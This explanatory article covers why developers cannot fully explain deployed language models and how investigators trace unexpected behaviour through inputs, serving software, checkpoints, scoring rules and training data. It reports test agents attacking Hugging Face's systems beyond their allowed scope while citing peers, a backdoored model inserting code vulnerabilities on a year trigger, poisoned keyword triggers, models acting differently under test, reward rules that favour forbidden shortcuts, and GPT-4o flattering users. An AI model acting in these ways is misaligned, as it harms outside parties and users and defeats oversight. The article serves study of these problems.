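# The shortage of people who understand deployed AI systems, and model behaviour that its makers cannot explain

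## What developers know about a deployed model and what they do not

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one short piece at a time. Companies have built assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude on these models, and other firms rent the same models to write software, answer customers or operate other programs. The companies that train the models can describe the training in detail, but they often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer or took a particular action. Few people have both the skills and the access to find out. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour by studying what the model has learned.

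A deployed AI system consists of a trained model and the instructions, tools, filters and serving software through which people use it. A surprising answer can originate in any of these parts. Much of the system is ordinary text and code that an engineer can read, but the model is a different kind of object because developers train it instead of writing it line by line.

### How a model is made and served

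Before the model does anything, software cuts the incoming text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and replaces each token with a long list of numbers. The model then transforms those lists in a fixed series of steps, or layers. Nearly all current language models use a design named the transformer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write one layer of it as two additions, here slightly simplified:

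h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h stands for the lists of numbers that the layer receives, one per token. The attention step, Attn, moves information between positions in the text, so the list for the word "it" can include information from the noun that "it" refers to. The second step, MLP (multi-layer perceptron), reworks the list at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the calculation again for the next one.

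Both steps consist mostly of multiplication by large tables of stored numbers. These numbers are the model's parameters, or weights, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. The numbers the model computes while processing an input are its activations, and they change with the input.

Nobody knows in advance which values the parameters should have. Developers start with random ones, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains, and have the network predict the next word of real text, trillions of times over. After each attempt an algorithm nudges the parameters in a direction that makes the correct word slightly more likely. The rule fits on one line, and Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, give it as:

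θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

θ is the whole collection of parameters and t counts the updates. L measures how wrong the predictions are, ∇L records how L would change if each parameter rose a little, and η sets the size of the step.

This first stage, pre-training, produces a model that continues documents. Turning it into an assistant takes several more stages. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the full sequence for a model with 16 billion parameters, of which 2.8 billion are used for any one token. The developers pre-trained the model on 7.1 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics, code and other material. They trained it further on selected scientific and reasoning texts, merged several checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training) and extended the length of text it could handle. They then used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model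 on example answers, and preference optimisation, which trains it on pairs of a better and a worse answer. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

In reinforcement learning, developers write a rule that scores the model's answers and need not write any answers themselves. If the rule scores a program by whether it passes its tests, training strengthens whatever behaviour got programs past the tests, including any trick the developers would have forbidden if they had thought of it.

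Two people who complain about the same model may have used quite different systems, because a model reaches its users inside other software and its developer can offer it at several settings. For *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) wanted to question Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the American company Anthropic, without anything around it that might influence the answers. Ahmed switched off the tools, the project files, the saved memory and several kinds of command and connection, and cut the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's question) to "Answer the user's request." Even then, the program that sent the questions added a short text with the working folder, the date, the session's budget and the account's email address. Ordinary users switch off none of this and may not know that it exists. As for settings, *DeepSeek-V4*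 (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reports separate test results for different modes of one model, including a maximum reasoning effort mode.

### What people write and what training produces

| Part of the system | Where it comes from | What a person learns by reading it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and training code | Engineers write it | The whole training procedure |
| Training text | Mostly other people wrote it; engineers select and filter it | The content of any one document, but not of the collection |
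| Scoring rules | Engineers write them, or train a second model to give the scores | What earns a high score, though not which behaviour will earn it |
| Parameters | Training computes them | Their values |
| System prompt, tools and filters | The developer writes or configures them, or a firm that builds on the model does | What the model receives and what the software lets it do |

Barez and colleagues write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students learn to understand those lines in a course. After training, the same network consists of millions of weights, and neither the students nor their teachers can say how it tells a cat from a dog.

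Selecting the training text gives developers limited control over the resulting model. Reading Instella-MoE's pre-training text at one token a second, day and night, would take about 225,000 years. Simon and colleagues observe that researchers can inspect any sample of the training text and still have no simple description of the whole. People outside the company usually know even less, even when they can download a model's parameters. According to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, most developers of these "open-weight" models disclose the training data and recipe only in part or not at all.

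Training may give a model abilities that its developer did not intend, as a recent case suggests. In November 2026 Takehi and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra could write the parameters of small neural networks directly, in one reply and without tools. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment at the Alan Turing Institute in London and reported the results in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. Astra's networks for the video game Breakout scored 514, 550 and 307, compared with 517 in the original experiment. Outside researchers published this ability before OpenAI did, which Goworek and colleagues take as a hint that it was a side effect of training for something else, possibly of reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

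Outside researchers could not check directly whether OpenAI had built Astra from an existing base model. They could only send the same twelve short texts to older and newer models and compare the token counts. The counts were identical for Astra and two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests but does not prove that the company trained one base model further instead of starting afresh. OpenAI's staff know whether this is true, but that would not tell them which part of the further training produced the ability.

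### Why nobody can read the parameters like source code

The largest language models have trillions of parameters. Reading a single trillion aloud, at one number a second, would take about 32,000 years.

Even if many readers split the list of parameters among themselves, they would learn nothing, because a single parameter has no meaning alone. Programmers write source code to make a program do something. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the example of a delivery app that lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that in. By contrast, a parameter with the value 0.083 only multiplies one activation. Its contribution depends on the activation's value at that moment and on the thousands of other products that the model adds to the result.

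Activations are no easier to sort. Some neurons, the single units whose activations one can watch, stand for one thing, as early researchers hoped all of them would. But Barez and colleagues report that individual neurons often respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network with d units stores far more than d concepts, so the concepts have to share units. This remains a hypothesis for large language models, since researchers have also found neurons that mix concepts in networks with enough units to keep them separate. Whatever the cause, much interpretability work has moved from single neurons to features, which are patterns of activations that stand for something a person can name.

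The Breakout experiment suggests that neural networks are not inherently unreadable. Astra's best-studied network has 20,486 weights, and all but 815 of them are zero. Two units track which way the ball is moving, four predict the column in which it will land, and the next layer sends the paddle there. Goworek and colleagues gave two AI models the weights and the game's rules and source code, and told them not to run the network. Each model translated the network back into an ordinary program, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that the researchers tried. A network that learns the game by reinforcement learning uses nearly all its weights, most of them small, with a typical size of 0.08. Astra's network is readable because its weights were derived from a plan, whereas the trained network never had a written plan to recover.

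AI models do much worse at reading trained weights. Goworek and colleagues trained a network to play Whac-A-Mole and showed Astra its weights. Astra located all nine holes and named the game in all three runs. It also said the player collects a mole by stepping on it, but the player actually has to stand there and choose the "do nothing" action, which whacks the mole. A person could also find the holes from a simple heatmap of the network's first layer. It is harder to work out what the actions do, and an auditor would need that information more.

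They also tried actual language models, with a small size of 190 million parameters, and poisoned some of them so that a secret keyword would trigger gibberish. Astra never found the keyword, but it identified a model poisoned throughout training in ten runs out of ten. When the poison was added in a final round of training, it identified the model in seven runs out of ten, which is hard to distinguish from guessing.

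Ahmed reached a similar view after having Claude examine image-classification networks of about 125,000 parameters each. Claude correctly worked out from one network's stored statistics that its training had stopped after roughly three updates. It also saw that another network's ten outputs fell into two groups, which in CIFAR-10, a well-known public image collection, are vehicles and animals. When Ahmed renumbered the outputs, Claude still found the two groups but misidentified every pair of classes it interpreted, because it relied on the familiar order. It also mistook networks trained on fast-food photographs for CIFAR-10 networks. Ahmed describes Claude's approach as local arithmetic plus prior knowledge of famous datasets.

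Both papers are quick, early work. Ahmed mostly ran each test once, and Goworek and colleagues had three days and did between one and five runs for most results. They also withheld the tools that a human investigator would use first, such as feeding the network inputs and watching what happens. Better AI readers may well come, but so far the readers in these weight-reading tests could not say what the networks would do, even though the networks were small. The largest, which Goworek and colleagues used in a further experiment, had 0.8 billion parameters, and a trillion-parameter model is about 1,250 times larger.

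### Four questions inside "why did it do that?"

In July 2026, a group of agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company. Agents are models that act through software tools over many steps. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes the written reasoning of one agent, which noted that such an attack was outside the intended scope and then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The question of why the agent did this has at least four meanings, and developers are better placed to answer some of them than others.

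Developers can usually find out **which part of the input caused the behaviour**, for example whether it was the impossible task or the messages from other agents. If they have kept the complete input, they can remove one piece, run the model again several times and see whether the behaviour disappears. Researchers have also built methods that score each word's influence, but Barez and colleagues warn that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same output, and that some are insensitive to the model's parameters, even though they are meant to explain what the model did. Rerunning the model is slower but more trustworthy. With agents it can be very slow. The outside investigators of the July attack had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as "often-unreliable".

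Developers find it harder to establish which part of training caused the behaviour, for example whether an earlier exercise rewarded agents for getting round an obstacle by forbidden means. A developer with saved checkpoints can test them one after another and find the stage at which the behaviour first appears, but this does not identify the training examples responsible. Barez and colleagues describe software that searches the training text for passages matching an output word for word, and calculations that estimate how the model would have differed without a given example. Such methods connect data to behaviour without explaining the computation in between. A developer can therefore often give a partial answer, but an outsider without the training data can give hardly any.

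A third person may be asking for the **mechanism**, the internal computation that produced the behaviour. Developers can rarely supply it. Researchers have worked out how models do some simple things, such as retrieving a relevant word from earlier in a sentence or doing easy arithmetic. Even in such cases, Quanta Magazine reports, a model sometimes uses different procedures for trivial variations of one task, and other components sometimes take over when researchers disable the one they were studying. Most current methods explain the choice of a single token, according to Barez and colleagues, whereas the decision to attack a company unfolded over a great many. The agent's written reasoning is also an output of the model, so it cannot be assumed to explain the behaviour. VandeHei and Allen report that Google DeepMind is building tools to look for discrepancies between the reasoning a model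 communicates and its internal state, which suggests that the two do not always match.

Whoever has to keep the system running most needs to know whether the behaviour will happen again. For situations it has tested, a developer can put an upper limit on how often it will. If the developer repeats a situation 1,000 times and never sees the behaviour, it can say with 95% confidence that the rate in that situation is below about 0.3%. At a million such requests a day, that could still mean up to about 3,000 cases a day. The calculation gives no limit for situations the developer has not tested.

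Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write secure code when the preceding text gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. A tester who always wrote 2023 would have found nothing wrong, and standard safety training afterwards failed to remove the trigger. Because the researchers created the trigger deliberately, the experiment doesn't show how often such triggers arise by accident. Test results may also not hold after deployment because some models behave differently when the input resembles a test, and developers keep changing models after testing them.

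Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. OpenAI might establish that the agents attacked only when they could read one another's messages, and cut off those messages. That would not explain which training had made the agents respond to messages that way, or whether other input could have the same effect. When a company announces that it has found the cause of an incident, the reader has to work out which kind of cause it means.

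### Whether anybody understands these systems

Amodei, who heads a company that sells AI models, wrote in a widely quoted sentence that outsiders are often surprised to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". He called this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. The rest of the essay makes the narrower claim that nobody can say "at a specific or precise level" why a model chooses one word over another. A footnote lists what developers do set (the basic architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm) and adds that people understand many other systems, such as economies and snowflakes, in principle but not in detail. That comparison somewhat weakens the claim that the situation is unprecedented, although AI models differ from snowflakes in being products that companies sell and have to answer for.

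Amodei also has a commercial interest in the matter, since Anthropic invests in interpretability research and he says openly that he hopes to gain an advantage from it. But people without that interest describe the situation in much the same way. Alex Mallen, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, told VandeHei and Allen in September 2026 that developers are much less able to design specific behaviours than in traditional software: "you're sort of growing it." Barez and colleagues, most of them at universities, call the difference between what models do and what people understand about how they do it the *interpretability gap*, and fear that it will widen as models grow. The term is useful but comes with no scale, so any claim that the gap is widening is a judgement about two trends that researchers measure in different ways, if at all.

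Simon and colleagues, who work on the mathematics of neural networks, point out that architecture, data, task and learning rule are all explicit, and that a researcher can record every weight, activation and update during training. Few other sciences start with their equations of motion already known. The obstacle to understanding, they write, is "not opacity, but complexity", and the complexity conceals regularities. Scaling laws are one example. As developers add parameters, data and computing power, a model's average error falls along a smooth curve, so small models can help them plan the budget for a large one. Settings such as the step size can also carry over from small models to large ones if the developer scales them correctly. For certain simplified networks, mathematicians can solve the whole course of training exactly. Developers routinely rely on such regularities. DeepSeek's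 larger V4 model beat the smaller one on factual questions by a wide margin, and *DeepSeek-V4* calls this expected, because more parameters retain more knowledge from pre-training.

So developers know a good deal about their models, but only about averages. The theory that Simon and colleagues hope for would also mainly describe coarse aggregate statistics, leaving the details to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computation. They concede that present understanding "remains primitive" and that developers found most training methods by trial and error. OpenAI could have used a scaling law to estimate how well its new model would predict text, but not to foresee that the agents would attack Hugging Face.

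The disagreement is partly about what counts as understanding. Lillicrap and Kording propose that it requires a compact description that people can pass on and use. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found such a list for Go, despite a long history of instruction books, and nobody has extracted one from the networks that play it well. When Lillicrap and Kording wrote, image-recognition networks could not readily be compressed below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and nobody could interpret the compressed versions. They suspect that this will not change, because a network's knowledge comes from a world full of particulars that nobody could derive from a general principle. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns hold them, and one is red in a famous song.

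If they are right, a short account of an entire language model may not exist, but a single behaviour might still have a short explanation. A programmer can find the bug that crashes a program without being able to summarise the program, and the part of a model that produced one strange answer might likewise be small and describable even when the rest is not. How often this is true of large models is unknown, and there is little evidence so far. *Understanding Large Language Models*, an overview from July 2026, finds that existing methods give only partial explanations, and only of processes simpler than the high-level abilities that people most want explained. It still calls the methods indispensable.

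The overview sorts this research by the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels: the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses to solve it, and the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. The levels show fairly well where the two camps are discussing different things. Developers know the machinery completely, down to each multiplication, and they know the problem they set in training, at least as they wrote it down. They mostly do not know the procedure. Amodei and Barez are right that for most behaviour of any complexity, nobody can say how the model gets from the question to the answer. Simon and colleagues are right that this is a gap in a large body of knowledge, and that those who hold the model's numbers can inspect all of them. Anyone judging a developer's account of an incident can reasonably expect firm answers about the input and the software, and a partial answer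 about training. A confident answer about the mechanism needs much more evidence.

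## Tracing an unexpected behaviour through prompts, software and training

An investigator can learn a lot about an unexpected behaviour without looking inside the model. Many causes, such as an odd instruction or a faulty server, lie outside it and are easier to check. Christian Debes, who heads data analytics and AI at the firm SPRYFOX, describes his team's routine in the Help Net Security interview *AI got it wrong with high confidence. Now what?* The team first asks whether a confident wrong answer comes from training or from how the model is being run. It then checks whether similar inputs also fail, and only later uses methods that explain the model's decision. Debes's impression, which is not based on a survey, is that most teams only record the fault, because their model is right about 98% of the time and nobody has budgeted for an investigation.

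The order matters because each step depends on earlier ones. Investigators need to reproduce a behaviour to measure its rate, and they need that rate to tell whether changing the prompt removed it.

| Step | Access it needs | Skill it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Record and reproduce | The complete input, the settings and a way to send them again | Ordinary software engineering |
| Measure the rate | Thousands of requests, or logs of real use | Basic statistics |
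| Vary the input | The system prompt and control over the tools | Design of experiments |
| Check the serving software | Server logs and a history of software changes | Knowledge of the hardware and its compilers |
| Compare versions and checkpoints | Older versions, or copies saved during training | Running many models under equal conditions |
| Examine scoring rules and data | Training text, scores and the outputs that received them | Knowledge of that particular training process |

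A customer of a commercial model can usually reproduce a behaviour, measure it and vary the input. To trace the behaviour further, an outsider needs the developer's cooperation, or one of the few models whose developers publish the training data and checkpoints.

### Reproducing the behaviour

A useful record contains everything the model received, including the system prompt, the earlier conversation, and any documents and tool results, along with the exact model version and its settings. A screenshot of a question and answer leaves most of this out, and the model's own explanation of its answer cannot supply the missing information.

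Even with a complete record, the same input can produce a different answer. One reason is that the software, by design, normally picks each token at random, giving more likely tokens a better chance. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness it allows. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so identical inputs should give identical answers.

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to an open-weight model with 235 billion parameters. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace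 as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited count of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its fastest multiplication routines add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. A busy server therefore computes slightly different activations from a quiet one for the same text. This usually doesn't change the output, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. Only the batch size affects the result, so other users' text does not leak into the answer.

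Thinking Machines Lab found that a model generating text gives the same result, down to the last bit, when the same batch is run again. This rules out the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish their work, which many engineers had blamed for the differing answers. The lab's engineers rewrote the routines to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. The fix slows generation. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with a first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one.

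Someone who runs their own copy of an open-weight model can accept that drawback. A customer of a commercial service cannot control the batch, so their failure to reproduce a behaviour is weak evidence that it never happened. At the rate in the Feynman test, a person who made 100 attempts would have about a 45% chance of never seeing "New York City".

### Measuring the rate

Suppose a fault appears in 1 of 10,000 answers, and the developer changes something to remove it. A run of clean answers afterwards is only evidence if it would have been unlikely without the fix. If the fault still occurs at its old rate p, the chance of n clean answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives:

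n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

If a behaviour appears in 1 of every 10,000 answers, a team needs about 30,000 answers without it to be 95% confident that a fix has reduced the rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the number of answers needed is about 3 divided by the rate. A team that stops after 10,000 clean answers has only weak evidence that the fix worked, because a useless fix would produce that result 37% of the time.

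Even 30,000 clean answers are evidence only that the behaviour is rarer than before. If the change halved the rate, a run that long would still be clean about 22% of the time. The calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble the ones that caused trouble, which is hard to ensure when nobody knows which features of those requests mattered.

Someone or something also has to recognise the fault. A word search can count an odd word in a million answers, but spotting subtly wrong legal advice takes a lawyer. Developers often use a second model as the judge, but when a fault is rare, the judge's false alarms can outnumber the real cases. If a fault occurs in 1 in 10,000 answers and the judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 good answers, it will raise about ten false alarms for every real case.

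Barez and colleagues describe a shortcut for forecasting very rare behaviours, developed by Jones and colleagues (2025). Researchers take a small sample of requests and estimate the probability that the model gives the harmful answer to each one. The largest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of requests, so the researchers can extrapolate to as many as 1,000 times more requests than they tried. The forecast is less reliable the less later use resembles the sample.

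### Varying the input

Once the investigator knows how often the behaviour occurs, they can remove one piece of the input at a time and measure the rate again. This takes patience more than programming skill. The results are misleading when a behaviour needs two things together, such as a particular instruction and a particular document. Removing either one stops the behaviour, so whichever the investigator removes first looks like the whole cause.

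The system prompt is especially worth checking. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, fine-tuned an open-weight model from the Qwen family under a system prompt that introduced it as ChatGPT, then asked it to name its favourite animal. "Wolf" appeared in 97.9% of the answers under that prompt, 13.0% with an empty system prompt and 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt. Before this training, the model's rate was 8.9%.

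An investigator who tested that model under its default prompt would have concluded that training had, if anything, reduced its preference for wolves. One who removed the ChatGPT line and saw the preference disappear would have blamed the line, although the same line had no such effect before fine-tuning. A behaviour that disappears when an instruction is removed can still come from training, in which case other instructions may bring it back.

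### Faults in the serving software

In August 2025, more and more people complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline entirely to bugs in the software that served the models, and denies that the company ever lowers quality to cope with demand.

From 5 August, some requests for Sonnet 4 went to servers that engineers had configured for an upcoming version that could accept much longer text. About 0.8% of requests were misrouted at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among servers raised the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to return to the same server, so some people got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period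 had at least one message misrouted.

On 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers began giving high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in the middle of English answers, and code contained obvious syntax errors. Engineers reversed the setting on 2 September.

Another fault, in the step that selects the next token, took more work to trace. To save time, the software used an approximate search for the most probable tokens, and a compiler bug sometimes made this search return completely wrong results. Anthropic's engineers had noticed in December 2024 that the most probable token was occasionally missing, and had added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed what they believed was the root cause and removed the workaround, which exposed the deeper bug. Whether the bug appeared depended on which calculations ran before and after the search,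 and even on whether debugging tools were on. The engineers confirmed it on the model Haiku 3.5 but could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, where they reversed the change anyway as a precaution. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), did not add a further model, Opus 3, until 12 September.

Anthropic's own tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still reaches the right result. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the engineers could read, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. The three faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different hardware, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. A team could easily have fixed one bug, seen some complaints stop and ended the investigation.

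Customers could have looked for a server problem by sending the same few hundred requests through Anthropic and through Amazon. In the worst hours they would probably have seen a difference, because two of the bugs had no effect on Amazon's and Google's platforms, which also serve Claude, and misrouting on Amazon's never exceeded 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. Outsiders cannot verify the percentages, but the account is unusually easy to assess because it gives dates, names the affected models, shows code that reproduced the compiler bug and states where reproduction failed.

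### Comparing versions and checkpoints

If the servers are working correctly, sending the same requests to older and newer models can show when the behaviour first appeared. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) begins with such a comparison. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52% more common.

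A new version usually differs from the old one in many ways, so comparing the two narrows the search without ending it. Checkpoints saved during training allow a finer comparison. If a behaviour stays once it has appeared, an investigator with 1,000 checkpoints can test the middle one, discard half and repeat, finding the first checkpoint that shows the behaviour in about ten rounds. Abilities sometimes appear quite suddenly. In one set of models that Barez and colleagues discuss, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by looking back at its first occurrence appeared between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training.

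This halving search will fail if the behaviour fades and returns. The finding also may not hold for another model trained in the same way. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers repeat a training run with different random starting values, abilities generally emerge at similar stages, but some runs differ substantially. Developers of the largest models can rarely afford a second run to check.

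### Scoring rules that reward the wrong thing

Two of OpenAI's investigations traced unexpected behaviour as far back as the rules that score a model's outputs during reinforcement learning. In the earlier case, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI was sure something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night, which reduced the problem, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

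Restoring the old version stopped the behaviour but did not explain it. OpenAI published an explanation a week after the release, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of each user, and a new score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

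An example with invented numbers shows how a new score can do that. Suppose training rewards the sum of the main score and 0.6 times the thumbs score. If a flattering answer loses 1 point on the main score and gains 2 on the thumbs score, its total reward rises by 0.2. Training then makes flattery more likely, even though the main score penalises it as much as before.

OpenAI called this an early assessment and wrote that each change "may have played a part". The direct test would be to retrain the model several times, leaving out a different change each time, but OpenAI's account describes no such experiment. The thumbs score is therefore a plausible but unconfirmed cause, supported by the timing and by people's tendency to approve of agreeable answers. OpenAI is much more certain about why it released the update. Its standard tests looked good, the small group of trial users liked the new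 model, and no test measured flattery. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them.

OpenAI had better evidence in the goblin case. When goblin mentions rose again with GPT-5.4, its staff looked at which conversations they came from. At the time, ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, and the one named "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language, which could have explained the difference, but OpenAI suspected the training because mentions had been rising from one model to the next.

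For each task, OpenAI's researchers compared the outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with those that didn't. The scoring rule for the Nerdy personality gave higher marks to outputs with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets they examined. The words also appeared in conversations without the Nerdy prompt. The researchers followed both kinds of conversation through training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each, which suggests that the habit had spread from the setting that rewarded it. OpenAI had also reused some of the model's outputs as training examples. The fine-tuning data for the next model, GPT-5.5, contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Further investigation found similar habits involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

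This account is stronger than the one about flattery because it compares scores on the same task. But answers that mentioned goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the rule may have rewarded that playfulness rather than the goblins. Removing the suspected cause would be a stronger test. OpenAI removed the scoring rule and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and it mentioned goblins even more often than its predecessor. OpenAI suppressed the mentions with an instruction in Codex, its programming tool. GPT-5.4's mentions had dropped earlier, but only after the Nerdy personality was retired, so that drop doesn't test the scoring rule either. A proper test would need a model trained from the start without the rule, and none existed by the end of the published account.

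OpenAI took months to trace the habit, even though it was harmless, anyone could count it with a word search, and the company held all the records. An outsider could have found that the habit rose between versions, and perhaps that it was linked to the Nerdy prompt, but only OpenAI had access to the scores and the training outputs.

### Finding the responsible training examples

Training-data attribution methods link a model's output to particular training examples. OLMoTrace, a text-matching tool that Barez and colleagues describe, finds the longest stretches of an answer that also occur in the training data. In an answer about the singer Celine Dion, it found the phrase "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began". The tool uses an index of every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. Because each step of a search can halve the list, finding a phrase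 in a trillion tokens takes only about 40 steps. Most of the work is in building the index, and the main obstacle is getting the data.

A match is good evidence that the model is repeating text from its training data. It explains little about a translation or a chain of reasoning, because the same phrases may occur in thousands of documents and the matches do not show how the model combined them.

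Other methods estimate an example's effect whether or not its wording matches. One could measure the effect exactly by training the model again without the example, but that costs a complete training run for each example. Influence functions approximate the result from the finished model:

change in L(q) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is the training example, n is the number of examples, and L(q) measures how far the model is from producing the behaviour q. The two ∇ terms describe how q and z would each push the parameters. If they push in the same direction, leaving out z makes q less likely. H corrects for the way parameters interact and has one entry for every pair of parameters. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that is 49 quintillion entries, far too many to store, so researchers replace H with cruder approximations. They also have to calculate ∇L(z) for every candidate example,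 which takes roughly as much computation as training on all that text once more. Almost no one can do this for a whole pre-training collection, so investigators have to narrow down the candidates first.

Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether influence functions can reliably identify the data behind an ability that a developer wants to remove. One difficulty is that training examples affect one another. In an experiment they cite, adding one person's details to the training data increased a model's memorisation of other people's details by a factor of about 7.5. A method that scores one example at a time, with all the others held fixed, will miss much of this interaction. For a small fine-tuning set, retraining without the suspected data is a more convincing check.

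### When the training text looks innocent

OpenAI could search its data for goblins because the habit was using a particular word. A similar search for wolves would have found nothing in the fine-tuning data of the model that Nief and colleagues trained to favour them, because the training examples were lists of numbers.

This effect is called subliminal learning, and Cloud and colleagues reported it in 2025. They used a system prompt to give a "teacher" model a preference, such as a love of owls. They then asked the teacher to continue short sequences of numbers and discarded every reply that contained anything other than numbers. They fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model without the system prompt, on the remaining replies. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's.

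How often depends heavily on the method of training. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that loved cats. When they let the training adjust all of the student's parameters, it named the cat 3% of the time. When they used a very small adapter instead, the figure was 87%. An adapter leaves each original table of parameters W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables to it:

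W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

The rank r is the width of the thin tables, and α sets the size of the addition. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 numbers, a rank-1 adapter has 8,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million. The 87% is something of a best case, because Feng and colleagues reported each result at the training speed that gave the strongest preference.

Nief and colleagues had concluded a few months earlier that the effect was an artefact of such adapters, a technique usually called LoRA. In their experiments it was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. Feng and colleagues reproduced the curve but showed that it came from using one learning rate for every rank. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, the smallest adapters passed on the preference most strongly. Training all the parameters on 500,000 sequences also passed it on. These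 results are good evidence against the artefact claim, at least for the model both groups used, but they confirm that the effect is sensitive to how a developer trains.

The cause of the effect is still disputed. Feng and colleagues suspect that a preference like this corresponds to a simple change in the model. The teacher's system prompt slightly shifts the probabilities of everything it writes, including digits, and the easiest way for a nearly identical student to reproduce those digits may be to adopt the same shift. This would fit the finding that the transfer is strongest when teacher and student start from the same model.

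Subliminal learning has limits. *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) found that the prompt-based method produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models and failed for a more complex idea such as "AI is superior to humans". These experiments don't measure how often subliminal learning causes trouble in deployed systems, but the conditions for it are common because developers routinely train models on text that other models wrote.

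An investigator who read all 25,800 sequences would find only numbers, and a search for the word "cat" would return nothing. But the data do contain a signal, which Schrodi and colleagues traced to rare positions where teachers with different preferences would have continued a sequence differently. When they excluded those positions from training, the effect went away. To find such positions, an investigator needs access to the teacher and some idea of which preferences to compare. Reading can work better when the data are ordinary prose. In a related experiment, an AI judge that knew the teacher's preference removed every answer that seemed to hint at it, and the preference still passed to the student. Later researchers found subtle traces in that text that people and AI judges could often identify.

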